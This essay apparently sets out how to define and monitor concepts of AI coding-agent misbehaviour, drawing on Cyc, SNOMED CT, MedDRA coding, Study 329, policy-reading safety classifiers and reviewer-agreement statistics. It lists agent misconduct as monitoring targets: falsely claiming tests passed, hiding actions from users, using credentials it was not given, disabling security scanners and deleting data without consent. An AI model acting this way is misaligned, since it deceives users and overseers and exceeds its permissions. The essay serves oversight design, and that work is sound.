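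*Microtheories*, by Kahlert and Sullivan, explains that a project to formalise common sense could not expect to be consistent throughout. Kahlert worked at Cycorp, which developed Cyc. The paper gives the example of three Norse poems that place the death of the hero Sigurd in a forest, in a hall and in bed. Each poem has its own microtheory, so Cyc can reason about any of them without reconciling the three. A microtheory inherits everything in the more general ones above it. In the version the paper describes, maintainers could not exclude individual inherited facts, so if they wanted only part of a general microtheory, they had to split it.

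Yuret doubted that microtheories solved the problem. Lenat had begun Cyc as an alternative to building a hundred separate, narrow expert systems, and dividing it into microtheories risked recreating them. It was also unclear how the system would know which microtheory to use for a query. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023. Lenat and Marcus still say that one of the most important tasks is working out where a conclusion drawn from two contexts holds.

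The invented company would soon run into this difficulty. Deleting a database without asking is serious on a live system and harmless on a throwaway copy. It is easy to write a separate rule for each context but harder to decide which context a session belongs to, and sometimes the agent caused the incident because it misjudged the context itself.

### The dispute over Cyc's results

In 1995 Lenat described Cyc prototypes, including one that checked databases for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. General commercial use took much longer, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the technology was ready after 31 years. In a sales document, *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp claims that large companies in healthcare, finance and energy trusted Cyc where machine learning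 had not been enough.

Lenat and Marcus give a more specific example from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had found many statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc searched for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link. A chain often implied something else that should be true of the patients, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient database.

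Critics judged Cyc against its ambition to match the breadth and depth of human knowledge. Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, called its solutions to the problems of representing knowledge "disappointingly weak". Lenat had predicted a system with human-level knowledge by the early 2000s, which Copeland took as a sign that he underestimated the task. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says Cyc's reception outside Cycorp was lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. Lenat and Marcus concede that, after 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and its command of language was worse than a chatbot's.

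Cyc's trouble with ordinary language matters more for a monitor than the missed forecast does. Defining 40 concepts doesn't require all of common sense, but much of a coding session is prose, and a logical rule can't be applied to a sentence until something has translated the sentence into logic.

### Wrong inferences in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records, uses a much weaker logic than Cyc, which lets a program called a reasoner work out its whole hierarchy quickly. SNOMED CT defines many concepts by their properties, and the reasoner uses these definitions to infer which concepts are kinds of others. A flawed definition can therefore produce false links that nobody wrote.

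In the January 2005 release of SNOMED CT, the reasoner inferred that amputating a finger is a kind of amputating a hand. *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, 2008) explains the error with a simplified model. SNOMED CT had three concepts for the hand: the entire hand, a part of the hand, and "hand structure", which covers both. Amputation of the hand was defined as an amputation located at the hand structure. Because a finger is a part of the hand, it counts as a hand structure, so amputating it met the definition. The definition should have referred to the entire hand, although "hand structure" is correct for injuries, since an injury to a finger is also an injury to the hand.

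Because the definitions were in logic, software could find the cause of the false conclusion. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn searched 379,704 axioms for a smallest set that was enough to produce it. A program that removed axioms one at a time and rechecked the conclusion had not finished after 24 hours. A program that tried to discard half of them at a time found a set of six in 26 minutes. When the program first narrowed the search to the 57 axioms that could bear on finger amputation, it took about half a second. No comparable method exists for prose, so if a language model misapplies a written policy, the team has to guess which sentence caused the error and try another wording.

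Such errors also affected concepts central to medicine. Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider reported in 2011 that SNOMED CT did not classify heart attacks as ischaemic heart disease and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. They judged the hierarchy too unreliable to use in their two projects without significant changes. But most of the errors were systematic, so correcting one faulty pattern would usually fix many concepts.

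A reasoner is much worse at finding omissions than contradictions, because a missing statement does not contradict anything. Wei and Bodenreider (2010), in *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, studied errors that human reviewers had found but the reasoner had missed, including a missing "is a kind of" link and a duplicate concept.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how missing and wrong subtype links affect searches in the records of about 7 million American patients. They used 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones that experts had confirmed and that were still uncorrected in the September 2023 edition. Because osteoarthritis of the knee was not listed as a subtype of arthritis of the knee, a search for knee arthritis returned 47,552 patients instead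 of 660,907. A wrong link caused a search for toxic metabolic encephalopathy, a brain disorder, to return 192,904 patients, of whom only 68,056 belonged in the results.

Many missing links mattered far less; one for infected blisters made a search miss only 77 of 29,885 patients. The number of errors in a hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to how many cases a search will miss. A search that misses 93% of the cases still returns a plausible-looking total. A team can test a hierarchy by searching for each broad concept and checking that the results include cases it already knows about.

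### Policies that a model reads each time

OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read a written policy, in October 2025. They grew out of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on many labelling tasks and rewarded when its judgement matched that of human experts. The tool learned to apply a policy, so the developers can change the policy without retraining it. OpenAI often launches a product under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

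OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested how well these models apply several policies at once:

| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

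OpenAI made the safeguard versions from the last two models, so the extra training added between 11 and 14 percentage points. It also raised the scores of these two fairly small models slightly above GPT-5's, though not on every test. On ToxicChat, a public set of questions that users put to a chatbot, GPT-5 scored 81.0% and the larger safeguard model scored 79.3% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

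The 46.3% score comes from a strict measure, which counts a text as correct only if the model matches the reference label for every policy it was given. If a model is right about each policy with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *k* policies right with probability *p*ᵏ. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. With ten, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. With 40, it would have to be right 98.1% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a confusing text tends to cause several at once, but the calculation shows that the invented company should expect a detector that is 99% accurate on each of 40 concepts to label only about two thirds of sessions correctly on all of them.

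Anyone on the team can read a written policy and object to it. The model also writes out its reasoning, which helps a reviewer see why it flagged a case. But that reasoning is not a reliable record. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A model can also misapply a clear policy. Auto mode's rule about consent was in plain prose, but the detector still mistook ordinary remarks for permission.

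### What labelled examples add and what they hide

OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. One likely reason is that experts make distinctions they would struggle to write into a policy, but a classifier can learn them from thousands of the experts' decisions. A small classifier is also faster and cheaper. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small classifiers over the traffic first and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner.

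When labelled examples define a concept, nobody can read the definition. If a manager asks whether the classifier counts an outdated test result as a false claim, the team can only try some cases to find out. If half the labellers counted such results and half did not, the classifier has learned a blend of the two, and no document records this. To change the definition, the team has to find the affected examples, relabel them and retrain the classifier.

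Rare concepts pose a more basic problem. On average, each of the invented company's 40 concepts appears in two or three sessions a month. If a good classifier needed 10,000 samples, half of them showing the concept, the company would take more than 160 years to collect enough real cases for each concept.

Developers can get around this by having a language model write the examples. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in 2025, start from a written list of the kinds of content that are permitted, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many requests and answers of each kind, and varies them by translating them and imitating known tricks for getting round safeguards. Anthropic then trains classifiers on the results. When the list changes, the developers can generate new data and retrain without asking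 people to relabel thousands of cases.

Training the classifier on examples that a language model writes from each entry keeps a readable statement of what the classifier should catch, but the statement and the classifier can still diverge. The examples cover only the cases the model generated, and if they misrepresent an entry, the classifier will learn the error. The company should therefore keep its few real cases for testing. After a year or two it will have enough to reveal a serious mismatch.

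### One concept in all three forms

In logic, the company could define "Claims a test passed that it did not run" like this:

(∀r)(∀t) ((claimsPassed(r, t) ∧ ¬(∃e)(runs(e, t) ∧ before(e, r))) ⇒ is-a(r, FalseTestClaim))

The new symbols are ¬ ("not") and ∃ ("there is"). For any report *r* and test *t*, if the agent claims in *r* that *t* passed and there is no earlier event *e* in which *t* ran, then *r* is a false test claim.

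Writing the axiom makes some decisions explicit. The axiom does not cover an agent that ran the test, changed the code and reported the old result, because an earlier run exists. It also does not cover an agent that ran the test, saw it fail and reported success, which would need a separate entry. The axiom treats the absence of a record as proof that nothing happened, but Lenat and Marcus warn that being unable to conclude that something is true is different from being able to conclude that it is false. If a separate server runs the company's tests and the session log leaves them out, the monitor will flag every honest report of those tests as a lie.

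As a written policy, the same concept might read:

> Flag the session if the agent tells the user that a test passed, but the test has not run since the agent last changed the code being tested. A run on the company's test server counts. Do not flag the session if the agent only says it expects the test to pass or repeats a result the user supplied.

As labelled examples, it would begin like this and continue for thousands of rows:

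| What happened in the session | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent reported that all 212 tests passed, and no test had run | Yes |
| The agent ran the tests, edited the code, and reported the earlier result as current | Yes |
| The agent stopped the tests halfway and reported that all had passed | Yes |
| The agent wrote that the tests "should pass now" | No |
| The user pasted in a successful result, and the agent repeated it | No |

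Labelled examples can settle cases that the axiom and the policy leave open. In the third row, neither specifies whether half a run counts as a run, so a labeller had to decide.

Formal logic is the better choice when the logs record the things that the definition refers to. For example, a short program can check whether a test ran, and whether it ran before or after an edit, the same way every time. A model with a written policy is better at interpreting language, such as deciding whether "everything is green" amounts to a claim that the tests passed. The company can split the concept between the two, using the model to find the claims and a program to look for the matching test runs.

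A written policy suits most of the other entries, at least at first. "Uses a credential it was not given" depends on what the user permitted, and users express permission in many ways. OpenAI recommends models that read a written policy for harms that are new or changing, subjects too subtle for a small classifier, and risks with few examples, if a slower answer is acceptable. Nearly all of these conditions apply to a new list of 40 rare concepts. Labelled examples work better once a concept is common and its definition has stopped changing, or when the monitor must decide too quickly or too often for a large model to read everything.

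Most teams will end up with a written policy and a collection of labelled cases, and the two will eventually disagree. The company should decide beforehand that the policy is the definition and the cases are tests of it. When they conflict, a named person should either correct the label or rewrite the policy. Without this rule, the detector's training data gradually becomes a definition that nobody can read.

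## Choosing how finely to divide the concepts and how to group them

One entry on the invented company's list is "Uses a credential it was not given". The safety team could split this entry by whether the agent found the credential in a file, in the computer's settings, or in another user's messages. The team could also merge it into a broader entry, such as "Exceeds its permissions". A reviewer reading a single alarm will usually want the detail. An analyst counting a month's alarms to see whether a new model behaves worse than the old one needs larger groups, because small counts vary a lot by chance. *A case report*, a 2008 paper on grouping side-effect terms, describes the same conflict in drug safety. Precise coding requires many specific terms, but statistical analysis requires links between them so that analysts can count similar cases together.

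### How splitting a concept hides a signal

Suppose the company expects five credential cases in two months and finds 12 after a model update. To judge whether this could be luck, the team can use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is *λ*, the probability of seeing *k* or more is

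P(*k* or more) = 1 − Σᵢ e^(−*λ*) *λ*ⁱ / *i*!, with *i* running from 0 to *k* − 1.

When 5 are expected, the chance of finding 12 or more is about 1 in 200, so the team has good reason to look into the new model.

Suppose the team had instead split the entry into three equally common ones, and the 12 cases fell evenly across them. Each entry would have 4 cases where 1.67 were expected, and a count at least that high happens by chance about 9% of the time. None of the three would stand out, although the same 12 incidents took place, a problem drug safety researchers call signal dilution.

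| How the team counts | Expected | Found | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 5 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Three entries, cases spread evenly | 1.67 each | 4, 4 and 4 | 0.09 for each |
| Three entries, cases concentrated | 1.67 each | 8, 2 and 2 | 0.0003 for the entry with 8 |

The last row supports splitting. If the new model has started taking keys from other users' messages and otherwise behaves as before, the narrow entry shows the change more clearly than the merged one. The probability of such a result by chance is only 0.001, even after tripling it to account for checking three entries. The team can't know in advance which pattern a new problem will follow.

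The Poisson assumption often fails for AI agents because incidents can share a cause. One badly configured project might produce six in an afternoon. Counts then vary more than the formula allows, so the chance of seeing 12 cases when five are expected is higher than 1 in 200. Counting affected projects instead of incidents partly corrects for this. The expected five is also an estimate, and a poor one if it comes from a few months of data.

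### What finer terms did to drug safety data

Before MedDRA, many drug companies coded side effects with WHO-ART, a smaller dictionary from the World Health Organization. Schroll and colleagues describe a study that looked for MedDRA equivalents of 315 WHO-ART terms, about a sixth of the total, and found 943, or about three for each. A coder could record insomnia under 11 Preferred Terms, and "pain" on a drug's label corresponded to 168. When researchers recoded one set of trial data from WHO-ART to MedDRA, the number of terms in use rose from 214 to 312.

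Coders can split a signal across these terms without making any mistakes. If one doctor writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", the coder will probably choose "Insomnia" for one patient and "Initial insomnia" for the other (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025, *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*). Moving up the hierarchy doesn't always bring related terms together. "Lethargy", "Listless" and "Fatigue" belong to three different System Organ Classes, the top level of the hierarchy.

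A rule that makes coding more consistent can have the same effect. Under the official coding manual that Schroll and colleagues examined, coders had to record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration, and as a suicide attempt only if that purpose was clearly stated in the report. This rule stops coders from guessing at motives but makes suicide attempts harder to find. A monitor's owner faces a similar choice with concepts such as "hides an action from the user", since an agent's log rarely includes the agent's reason for leaving something out.

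Schroll and colleagues conclude that MedDRA's finer terms have made harms harder to detect, and suspect that this partly explains why trials often miss important ones. Their argument is plausible, but most of their evidence is counts of terms rather than of missed harms. Finer terms also had an advantage in the 1997 comparison of MedDRA with the older COSTART dictionary, where several new side effects appeared because MedDRA split the broad groups that had contained them.

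### The paroxetine trial

Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, shows how much damage a badly chosen category can do. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial between 1994 and 1998. It gave 275 adolescents with major depression paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. Coders recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a label from the company's in-house dictionary that normally means rapid changes of mood. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001.

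In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) recoded the trial doctors' original words with MedDRA, which has direct terms for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They coded the words before adding the name of the drug each patient had taken. The table shows how many patients each account recorded as having suicidal or self-injuring behaviour.

| Account of the trial | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
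|---|---|---|---|
| Published article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's full report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the reanalysis also covers the period when patients were coming off the drug. It includes two possible cases, one on imipramine and one on placebo, and Le Noury and colleagues accept that other coding decisions would give different figures. They disclosed that two of them had worked for people suing the manufacturer, GSK. GSK has denied that the 2001 article was false or misleading. But the choice of label mattered even on the article's own figures (five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo), because a doctor reading that these patients had "emotional lability" would not have known that they were suicidal.

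The coders also put some suicidal cases under other labels, including aggression and "exacerbation of depression", so the cases were spread across labels as well as hidden by them. Study 329 was not the only trial with this problem. *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 article on antidepressant warnings, describes a review of trial reports for paroxetine and three other antidepressants. The review found suicide attempts under "emotional lability" and "worsening depression", although the accompanying case descriptions made clear that they were attempts.

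The article's grouping of terms hid a further difference. Keller and colleagues combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, the counts are 61 and 15. Including these common, mostly harmless complaints made a fourfold difference look less than twofold. Counting an agent's clumsy file edits together with its unauthorised deletions would hide a difference in deletions in the same way.

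The article also listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients, which in the paroxetine group meant five people. A harm that affected 12 patients would be left out of the table if coders split it evenly over three terms, with four under each. Any monitoring dashboard that shows only the most common concepts has this problem, and it gets worse as the list is divided more finely.

### Queries that gather the scattered terms

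The FDA told companies in 2005 to count events such as sedation, somnolence and drowsiness together if they represent the same phenomenon. MedDRA's Standardised Queries were already available for this kind of grouping. A query typically contains 50 to 200 terms, which can include symptoms, diagnoses and test results. MedDRA version 24.1 had 109 queries, according to *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, a 2024 study that used them.

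Evidence is mixed on how much people use standardised MedDRA queries to group terms. Schroll and colleagues reported in 2012 that users rarely did this, but their source was a survey with only 12 respondents. Chang, Mahmood and colleagues (2017), in *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses*, found 1,290 completed searches in the FDA's reviews of 184 drug applications approved between 2006 and 2015, and the number rose over the period. They looked only at applications that mentioned the queries, so their figures don't show what share of all applications used them.

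Where a query had both a narrow and a broad version, 39% of searches used only the narrow one, 9% used only the broad one, and 14% compared the two. For the rest, the reviews did not specify the version. About 18% of all searches appeared to support a regulatory decision, such as adding a warning to the label. Chang and colleagues recommend screening with the queries and then checking the individual cases, because a match can be weak evidence. The query for acute pancreatitis, for example, can return a patient whose only matching symptom is nausea. The reviews mentioned checking cases directly for only 40% of the searches that found any among patients on the drug.

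The FDA's Office of New Drugs has since written 104 groupings of its own, which Proestel and colleagues describe. Each has a narrow version, limited to terms that very likely indicate the condition, and a broad version, which adds terms that only suggest it. For depression, the narrow version includes "Major depression" and "Depression postoperative", and the broad version adds terms such as "Crying", "Apathy" and "Suicide attempt". Three reviewers independently sorted the terms for each grouping under written rules, and a working group settled their disagreements.

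These groupings also include cases that seem to have another explanation. MedDRA's own query for acute pancreatitis leaves out alcoholic pancreatitis, on the presumption that a drug did not cause it. The FDA's version includes it, partly because the doctor may have been wrong to blame alcohol. The invented company should likewise include incidents that a reviewer has blamed on a user's vague instructions, because if these become more common after a model update, the instructions may not be the cause.

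The FDA tested the groupings on 459 trials by checking whether patients on a drug known to cause a condition had more events in the matching grouping than patients in the control arm. They did for 93% of the narrow groupings and 94% of the broad ones. This is encouraging, but the test was not hard, because any excess counted as a success, however small, and a worthless grouping would pass about half the time by luck. The FDA has not yet compared its groupings with single terms in the same trials, so it is still unclear how many harms the groupings reveal that reviewers would otherwise miss.

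Grouping terms cannot make up for a wrong code. *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, a 2011 study, searched for suicidal behaviour with a narrow query of 11 terms. This search misses every suicide attempt coded under any other term. Adding "emotional lability" to the query would recover attempts coded that way, but an analyst would have to suspect the miscoding already to know to add it.

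### Why one hierarchy is not enough

MedDRA assigns each Preferred Term one primary System Organ Class, which determines where the term appears in standard summary tables, and users may not change it. Researchers running an HIV trial wanted groupings that fitted their own medical questions, so they wrote a procedure for choosing the most suitable class for each event. Schroll and colleagues report that the procedure changed 23% of the primary classes. The original classes were not necessarily wrong, because an infection can belong with other infections or with diseases of the organ it affects, and the better choice depends on what the analyst wants to know.

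Some conditions don't fit within a single branch. Anaphylactic shock can affect the kidneys, liver, heart and lungs, but MedDRA's High Level Terms group only terms within the same organ class, as *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (2019) points out. Some branches also group unrelated symptoms. To collect every term for abdominal pain, Proestel and colleagues would have had to combine at least two High Level Terms, one of which also contains hiccups and bad breath.

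A grouping that suits one task may not suit another. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* (2022) proposes groups of near-synonyms to make drug labels easier to read, and warns against using them to detect new harms. A doctor reading a label needs a short list of recognisable conditions, but a safety reviewer also wants the abnormal test results that might be early signs of a condition.

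Software can now propose groups based on what the terms mean. *SHIELD* (2026) clusters side effects by computed similarity instead of using MedDRA's hierarchy. *Knowledge-based Graphical Method for Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trials* (2025) describes a related method that recovered all the expected safety signals in three older trials, though three trials with known answers are a small test. "Deleted the file the user named" and "deleted a file the user did not name" are almost the same sentence, but a monitor may need to put them in different groups. Automatic clusters are probably most useful as suggestions for a person to accept or reject.

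### Merging concepts until people agree

People often can't apply fine concepts consistently, which gives researchers who study word meanings another reason to prefer coarse ones. WordNet, for example, distinguishes a bank as a financial institution from a bank as the building it occupies. Either sense fits "she went to the bank", so two careful annotators may choose differently. *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically* (Martha Palmer, Hoa Trang Dang and Christiane Fellbaum, 2007) reports how often annotators agreed when assigning WordNet senses to verbs for a 2001 competition. They chose the same sense about 71% of the time, and agreement rose to about 82% when closely related senses counted as one.

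*OntoNotes* (2006), by Eduard Hovy, Mitchell Marcus and colleagues, describes a project to annotate a large collection of text. A linguist grouped each word's WordNet senses, and annotators tried the groups on a sample of 50 sentences. If they agreed less than 90% of the time, the linguist revised or clarified the groups before full annotation began. Higher agreement also helps programs that learn from the annotations, because they receive fewer contradictory examples.

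The rule has a serious weakness for a safety monitor. Merging two concepts cannot reduce the agreement rate, because people who chose the same narrow concept will also choose the same broad one. A list with one entry would produce 100% agreement. Higher agreement after a merge is therefore not evidence that the new concept is more useful.

Suppose two of the company's reviewers judge whether the user had authorised each of 100 deletions, and they agree on 80. If the team merges the two concepts into "deletes a file", the reviewers will agree on all 100, but the monitor can no longer separate ordinary work from destruction of the user's data. Most of the examined errors in Claude Code's auto mode were also about consent. When people disagree about a distinction like this, the team should keep the distinction and improve the rule.

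However, keeping a distinction that people cannot apply makes the counts less accurate. If reviewers often guess whether a deletion was authorised, they will misclassify some in both directions, and a real difference between two models will look smaller than it is. For each disputed distinction, the team should ask whether it would change what the monitor does. If stopping a session depends on whether the user gave permission, the team should keep the two concepts, add examples to the rule and let reviewers answer "cannot tell". If nobody would act differently, as with a credential from a file and one from the computer's settings, the team can merge the two concepts whenever reviewers struggle to tell them apart.

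### Record finely and fix the groups in advance

A team can combine narrow codes later, but to split a broad one it must go back to the cases. Le Noury and colleagues could recode Study 329 because the doctors' original wording had survived. The work was still slow, and with access to about 77,000 pages through a remote desktop, they examined the case forms of only 93 of the 275 patients. Those forms contained 23 adverse events on paroxetine that the drug company's listings had left out. The invented company should therefore store the narrowest code that the evidence supports, a short description of each incident, and a link to the relevant part of the log. If the log doesn't show where the agent found a credential, the reviewer should use the general entry instead of guessing.

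The team then defines groups over the narrow codes. Each group can have a narrow and a broad version, and a concept may belong to several groups:

| Group | Narrow version | The broad version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the user | Claims a test passed that it did not run; hides an action from the user | Leaves an error message out of its summary |
| Gets round a restriction | Uses a credential it was not given; switches off a security scanner | Opens a file of passwords; repeats a command after a refusal |
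| Weakens security | Switches off a security scanner; publishes a secret key | Installs an unapproved package |

Rozenfeld and colleagues' GAVEL uses a similar arrangement for detection, with rules that combine 23 narrow concepts. In the company's monthly analysis, the team would count incidents for each concept, each group and the whole list. The concept counts would best show a change concentrated in one concept, while the group counts would best show a change spread across several. When a group's count rises, a reviewer should look at the concepts inside it, as the FDA expects its own reviewers to do, to see whether one accounts for the increase.

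The team should write the groups down before it looks at the month's data. Otherwise it can keep regrouping the concepts until the data look alarming or harmless. Forty concepts can form 780 different pairs. If the team tested every pair and treated any result with a probability below 0.005 as a signal, it could expect up to four false signals by chance. A manager who wants to release a new model can also find a grouping that dilutes a real problem. Schroll and colleagues raise the same worry about drug trials, where analysts often know which patients took the drug and where official guidance recommended designing some groupings after the data were in.

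PHUSE, an industry association for people who work with clinical data, advises drug companies on how to plan and document their groupings in a trial's analysis plan. MedDRA's maintenance organisation requires anyone who changes a Standardised Query to call it a modified query instead. The company could similarly give each group a version number, so that nobody compares "Misleads the user" in March with a different group of the same name in June.

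The team can still explore new patterns after fixing the groups. If an analyst notices in April that three concepts have risen together and seem to share a cause, the team should read those sessions at once, because a real incident needs attention even if the rise is not statistically significant. To check whether the pattern is more than chance, the team can add the three concepts as a new group and test it on May's sessions, which were not used to choose the group.

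## Testing whether experts apply the concepts alike

A monthly count of "Hides an action from the user" is only useful if reviewers agree on what counts as hiding. If one reviewer flags every omission from an agent's report and another flags only serious ones, the count will depend on who was working that month. The invented company can check for such disagreement before it builds any detectors by having two people code the same sessions and comparing their answers.

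### Running the test

Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, used a design worth copying. They divided 708 lines of diagnoses from hospital letters between two rheumatologists, who coded them separately in SNOMED CT, and gave 291 of the lines to both. The rheumatologists did not know which lines were shared, so they could not take extra care over them. A panel of four clinicians, including the two coders, then agreed on the correct codes for a sample of the shared lines, and an outside physician decided when the panel could not agree.

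Comparing the coders with each other measures their consistency, and comparing each coder with the panel estimates how often that coder was right. That estimate may be a little too high, because the panel could see the original codes.

The company needs two reviewers who did not help write the rules, because authors tend to apply what they meant instead of what they wrote. Both read the same real sessions using only the written rules, and they may answer "cannot tell". They do not discuss the cases or see any detector's results until both have finished. A third person then settles each difference and records the reason for it. Most of the test sessions should be ones picked out by a loose screening question, because only one session in 1,000 contains a listed behaviour.

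### Why 98% agreement can be poor

Suppose the two reviewers judge 1,000 screened sessions for a single concept, with these results:

| | Second reviewer flags it | Second reviewer does not |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags it | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer does not | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 of the 1,000 sessions, so their percent agreement is 98%. Almost all of that comes from sessions in which neither saw anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

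κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged as many sessions as before but chose them at random. Each reviewer flags 2% of sessions, so *p*ₑ = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.961. Kappa is therefore (0.980 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

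Positive agreement ignores the sessions that neither reviewer flagged:

positive agreement = 2 × (flagged by both) / (flagged by first + flagged by second) = 20/40 = 50%.

If one reviewer flags a session, there is only an even chance that the other does too.

Real studies show the same gap between percent agreement and kappa. *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007) had two coders match a list of diagnoses to SNOMED CT and judge whether each match was complete or partial. They agreed on 89% of the judgements, but kappa was only 0.49 because both coders called more than 85% of the matches complete. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) asked pairs of people about persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between AI agents. The pairs agreed 68% of the time on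 one set of questions, with a kappa of 0.27, and 76% of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.14. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement on the first set and 72% on the second.

Kappa also has a drawback, because it changes with the mix of cases. If the company dropped 940 of the 970 uneventful sessions from its test, percent agreement would fall to 67% and kappa to 0.25, even though the reviewers' judgements had not changed. Positive agreement would still be 50%, so it is better for comparing tests with different shares of uneventful sessions.

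Conventions for describing these statistics in words conflict. *Lies We Can See* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.79 strong agreement. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 and calls it tentative, because by a common convention only 0.8 or more is good. Alpha is a measure related to kappa that also works for three or more coders. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

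None of these statistics shows how the reviewers disagree. Suppose the first reviewer had flagged only 10 sessions, and the second had flagged the same 10 and 20 more. Percent agreement would still be 98%, kappa 0.49 and positive agreement 50%. But here the second reviewer is stricter, and the team could resolve this by agreeing on how serious an omission must be to be flagged. In the original table, each reviewer flagged sessions that the other did not, which suggests that they understand the concept differently. The team should therefore publish the four counts along with any statistic.

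### How professional coders did

For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (2007), Andrews, Richesson and Krischer sent 319 questions from medical research forms, with their answers, to three companies that sell coding services, and asked them to choose the SNOMED CT concepts that captured the core of each question. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, three physicians coded in SNOMED CT using two browsers, the programs coders use to search for terms.

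The EU-funded project ASSESS CT tested whether SNOMED CT was suitable for use across Europe. Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues analysed the project's English results in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (2018). Two medically trained annotators had coded 20 fragments of clinical text, and two experts then wrote a reference version.

For drug side effects, Schroll and colleagues found only one study that compared coders, in which two experienced coders new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from a clinical trial. *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (Camon, Barrell and colleagues, 2005) describes the first such test for the Gene Ontology. Three curators exchanged 30 papers they had already coded, and each recoded the papers they received without seeing the earlier choices.

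| Coders | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three coding companies | 319 research questions, SNOMED CT | 33% on the same concept |
| Three physicians | SNOMED CT, with two browsers | 44% with one browser, 53% with the other |
| Two ASSESS CT annotators | 231 chunks of text, SNOMED CT | 21.6% matched both each other and the reference |
| Two rheumatologists | Lines of diagnoses, SNOMED CT | 73% exactly the same |
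| Three curators | 30 papers, Gene Ontology | 39% the same term, 19% a broader or narrower one |
| Two trial coders | 260 side effects, MedDRA | 88% the same Preferred Term, about 95% at a higher level |

These figures can't be used to rank the lists, because the tasks were too different. The MedDRA coders received one event at a time, while the ASSESS CT annotators had to divide running text into chunks and could give each chunk several codes. Del-Pinto and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter a lot. Their rheumatologists agreed exactly on 82% of lines for which each used a single code, but on only 8% of lines that needed more. A coding session can contain hundreds of actions, so the company should ask reviewers to judge one action or one claim at a time.

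Some of the disagreement comes from omissions. In Camon and colleagues' study, 43% of the curators' choices had no counterpart in the same branch of the hierarchy. The three curators reviewed the results together and judged 94% of the choices correct, but each had found only about 72% of the valid terms. Reviewers who write down whatever seems notable will similarly leave out concepts that others record. Asking reviewers for a yes or no on each concept avoids this, though with 40 concepts the team may have to give each reviewer only part of the list.

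Other disagreements are near misses, and whether these matter depends on what someone will do with the code. Distance in the hierarchy is not a reliable guide. Of the two rheumatologists' codes, 95% were within three steps of each other. But the panel rejected "Disorder of colon" as a code for mild colitis, although it was only one step from the correct answer, and accepted some codes that were more than three steps away.

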